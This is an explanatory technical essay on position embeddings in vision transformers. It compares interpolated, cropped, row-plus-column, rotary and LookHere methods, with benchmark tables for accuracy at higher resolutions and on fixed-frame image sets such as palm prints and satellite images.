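In an ordinary vision transformer, the patch numbers are arbitrary labels, so any grid pattern in the position embedding table must come from the data. If the code resizes the table during training, it also has to specify which vectors are neighbors, because bilinear resizing blends adjacent vectors in the 7 by 7 table. Shuffling the table's places would therefore change the model.

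The effect is visible before training starts. The table below gives the average cosine similarities for three kinds of position table filled with independent random vectors. In the last kind, each position's embedding is the sum of one vector for its row and one for its column.

| Other patch | One vector per patch | 7 by 7, stretched to 30 by 30 | Row plus column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next patch in the same row | 0 | 0.94 | 0.5 |
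| Diagonal neighbour | 0 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Same row, 10 columns away | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Distant in both directions | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The stretched table has strong locality before any training. Adjacent patches are less than a quarter of a step apart on the original grid, so their embeddings are blends of nearly the same vectors. But the table has no cross, because patches more than two original steps apart share no vectors. A bright spot in a FlexiViT similarity map would therefore be weak evidence of learning, while long arms along the row and column would still have to be explained by training.

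Plotting the stored 7 by 7 table avoids the blending, but resizing the table during training could still produce some locality, even from images without spatial structure. If the gradients from all 900 patches of a 30 by 30 grid were unrelated, two adjacent vectors in the stored table would still receive gradients with a correlation of about 0.25, because the patches between them contribute to both. The same applies to DINOv2, whose code also resizes its table during training. A control would be to train such a model on independent random patches, as Jelassi, Sander and Li did with an ordinary table, and subtract any pattern that appears.

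### Cropping the position table

RO-ViT, which Kim and colleagues trained on images with captions, is meant for finding objects in 1,024-pixel images, where the grid is 64 by 64, but it is pretrained on 224-pixel images with a 14 by 14 grid. In pretraining, the code enlarges the position table to 64 by 64, cuts out a random rectangle, resizes the rectangle to 14 by 14 and adds it to the patch embeddings. The image itself is not cropped, so the model processes it as if it were a region of a larger picture.

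The researchers measured average precision, a detection score, on rare object types the detector had not been trained to find. An ordinary learned table scored 21.4, fixed sine and cosine vectors 21.7, and no position embeddings 18.7. Cropping the table raised the score to 23.8. When they froze the pretrained network and trained only the added detector layers, cropping made a larger difference, raising the score from 9.7 to 16.2. Fine-tuning the pretrained network evidently repairs part of the mismatch between the two grids.

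RO-ViT's similarity maps are more symmetrical around the centre than the baseline's, and their values are closer to 1 or −1. Kim and colleagues conclude that the embeddings acquire more structure in pretraining. Some of that structure comes from the method. For example, if the rectangle covers half the table's width and height, its 7 by 7 positions stretch over 14 by 14 patches, so neighbouring patches receive blends of the same vectors.

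Cropping also breaks the link between a position in the table and a fixed place in the photograph. A vector from the middle of the table can go to the top-left patch of one image and the bottom-right patch of another. Only the order from left to right and top to bottom stays the same. This probably makes the maps more symmetrical, since training can't as easily fit the table to patterns such as sky at the top. Values near −1 must come from training, however, because blending unrelated vectors can't make two embeddings point in opposite directions.

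The full RO-ViT also differs from the baseline in its loss, which gives more weight to difficult examples, so the plots don't isolate the effect of cropping. The baseline is better evidence on whether images alone produce locality. Its code did not crop or resize the table in pretraining, yet nearby patches still had similar embeddings.

### Separate tables for rows and columns

NaViT, which Dehghani and colleagues built for images of any shape, adds a learned row vector to a learned column vector, so the cross in its similarity plots is built in, as it is for the row-plus-column table of random vectors above. Locality is not built in, because the vectors of adjacent rows start out unrelated. In a similarity plot of NaViT, a gradual decline along the arms of the cross would therefore be evidence of learning, but the cross itself would not, which is the opposite of FlexiViT.

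Separate row and column tables suit images of varying shape because they need less data to cover the grid. A 512 by 128 pixel image has 32 columns and 8 rows of 16-pixel patches, and a 128 by 512 image has 8 columns and 32 rows. Training on both shapes covers all 32 row vectors and all 32 column vectors, which is enough for a 32 by 32 grid. A full table with one vector for each combination of row and column would have 1,024 vectors, and those for the bottom-right area would keep their random starting values.

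Dehghani and colleagues compared position embeddings in Base models trained on images of varying size, with areas equal to those of squares 160 to 352 pixels wide. Separate tables for rows and columns gave better results across resolutions than a full two-dimensional table with an entry for each row and column pair. The two-dimensional table did especially poorly on larger images, which they attribute to pairs that never occurred in training. Adding the row and column vectors worked better than multiplying them or joining them end to end.

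NaViT with separate tables also beat an ordinary vision transformer with an interpolated table, but the ordinary model trained only on 256-pixel images, so NaViT's advantage may come from varied training rather than from its position embeddings.

They also considered two ways to number the rows and columns. Absolute numbering counts patches, so the tenth column always gets the same vector. Fractional numbering measures each column's position as a fraction of the image's width, so the middle column always gets the same vector. Fractional numbering needs no new vectors for a larger image, much like interpolation, but it partly hides the image's shape.

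### From 224 to 1,024 pixels without retraining

A fairer comparison of position methods holds the training constant. In *LookHere*, Fuller, Kyrollos and colleagues trained Base models with 16-pixel patches on 224-pixel ImageNet images, using eight combinations of training settings for each method. They then tested the best model for each method on larger images without further training. At 1,024 pixels, the grid has 4,096 patches instead of 196.

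| Position method | 224 | 320 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned table | 79.5% | 79.9% | 75.9% | 66.0% | 55.7% |
| Row and column tables | 79.9% | 79.7% | 75.0% | 63.7% | 50.5% |
| Fixed sines and cosines | 79.1% | 79.5% | 75.4% | 65.5% | 53.7% |
| Learned Fourier features | 79.7% | 79.8% | 75.7% | 66.0% | 54.6% |
| Learned relative offsets | 79.9% | 79.9% | 72.6% | 57.2% | 36.8% |
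| Distance penalty (2D-ALiBi) | 79.5% | 80.4% | 78.9% | 73.0% | 63.6% |
| Rotary (2D-RoPE) | 80.4% | 81.4% | 79.2% | 71.3% | 51.4% |
| LookHere, 45-degree version | 81.1% | 82.5% | 81.6% | 78.1% | 73.2% |

The learned table improves slightly at 320 pixels and then gets worse at larger sizes. Separate row and column tables do slightly better than the learned table at 224 pixels but worse at every larger size, which is the opposite of what one might expect from NaViT. This suggests that separate tables help mainly when training includes many sizes and shapes.

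Methods without a position table also lose accuracy, so interpolation can't be the whole problem. Fuller and colleagues blame changes in how attention heads behave. In the model with relative offsets, for example, one head collected information from just above each patch at 224 pixels but from other parts of the image at higher resolutions. Their method, LookHere, sets such behaviour in advance. Instead of adding position vectors, it restricts most heads to patches in one direction, such as up or to the right, and lowers the attention scores of distant patches.

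The comparison slightly favours the distance penalty, the rotary model and LookHere, because the researchers tuned one setting for each of them at each resolution on held-out images but only interpolated the learned table. Enlarging small photographs could also have distorted the results, so they collected 5,000 photographs with a true resolution of 1,024 pixels. Accuracy with the learned table still fell from 88.3% at 224 pixels to 65.1% at 1,024, and with LookHere it fell from 89.5% to 80.5%.

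A little fine-tuning removes much of the difference between methods. At 384 pixels, the rotary model led the learned table by 2.1 points without fine-tuning and by 0.9 points after five epochs at that size.

### Why rotary models have no table to plot

Rotary position embedding leaves the patch vectors alone and rotates the queries and keys inside attention. In the simplest case, along a single line, the code treats each pair of numbers in a query or key as one complex number. It rotates the query of patch n by the angle nθ and the key of patch m by mθ. The score between them is then

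$$\text{Re}\!\left[q_n k_m^{*}\, e^{i(n-m)\theta}\right]$$

where the star marks the complex conjugate and Re takes the real part. The score depends on position only through the difference n − m. Each pair of numbers has its own θ, so a head combines fast and slow rotations.

A rotary model stores a short list of rotation speeds rather than a vector for each position. These speeds give an angle for any position, including those beyond the training grid. Heo, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Rotary Position Embedding for Vision Transformer*, therefore expected rotary models to handle larger images well. They report that the models keep their accuracy as resolution rises, and that rotary embeddings also improve object detection and the labelling of image regions.

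Fuller and colleagues' results only partly support this. Their rotary model beat the learned table by 1.5 points at 320 pixels and by 5.3 at 768, but trailed it by 4.3 at 1,024. Rotary embeddings define an angle for every position, but the model has never been trained on the combinations of angles that occur at long distances.

Their rotary model was axial, using half the rotations for the row and half for the column. Heo and colleagues argue that an axial model can't represent diagonal directions properly. In their mixed version, each rotation has one learned speed for the row and another for the column, so the angle can change along any direction. This adds only about 0.01% to a Base model's parameters. When they rebuilt a spatial pattern from each version's rotations, the axial version left streaks along the row and column, and the mixed version marked locations more sharply.

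Those streaks are related to the cross in a learned table. If all queries and keys are identical, the rotary score depends only on the offset between two patches, so it can be drawn as a map. *Neural strategy of cognitive map representation informs position encoding in visual transformer* (Chu, He and colleagues, 2026) drew this map for axial rotary embeddings and found a cross-shaped ridge. The score is the sum of a row part and a column part, and a sum of this form also produces the cross in a position table. The ridge is there before training, so it reflects the designers' choice of axes and not anything learned from photographs. It is also fairly shallow. The standard deviation of the score across directions is 0.7% of the mean at a distance of one patch and 5.8% at 16 patches.

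### Images with a fixed frame

A rotary model treats the same offset alike everywhere in the image, which should help when objects can appear anywhere. A learned table can instead give each place its own meaning, which should help when the same place always shows the same thing. Chu and colleagues trained small vision transformers from scratch on five sets of images and found results in both directions:

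| Images | Learned table | Learned table with distance penalty | Axial rotary | Best multi-direction rotary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-100) | 57.0% | 58.8% | 64.8% | 65.1% |
| Fingerprints | 88.5% | 85.9% | 96.2% | 96.6% |
| Retinal scans | 71.2% | 72.7% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| Palm prints | 85.5% | 85.9% | 78.0% | 82.2% |
| Satellite images | 94.7% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 91.5% |

The last column gives the better of two versions of their own rotary method, which uses two or three axes and rotates them by a different amount in each head.

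The learned table beat the rotary methods on palm prints and satellite images. Chu and colleagues attribute this to the fixed frame of both kinds of image. The palm images are aligned to the valleys between the fingers, so a given patch always shows about the same part of the hand. The explanation is convincing for palms but less so for satellite images, because a road or a field can lie anywhere in them even though they all have the same scale.

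Each method was trained once per experiment, except in the satellite experiment, which used three runs per method. The results table gives the best test score reached during training, although scores at the end of training were nearly the same. The pattern also comes from comparing only two datasets with three others, and the two groups differ in much more than alignment. Randomly shifting and rotating the palm images would directly test whether the fixed frame explains the result. If it does, the learned table should no longer outperform the other methods.

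The distance penalty is another way to build the grid into a learned table. During training, it pushes the distances between position embeddings to match the distances between nearby patches. In these runs it raised accuracy on three datasets and lowered it on two, by at most 2.6 points either way. But over the three satellite runs, it had the highest average of all nine methods tested. Locality in such a table would be expected, since the training objective directly encourages it.
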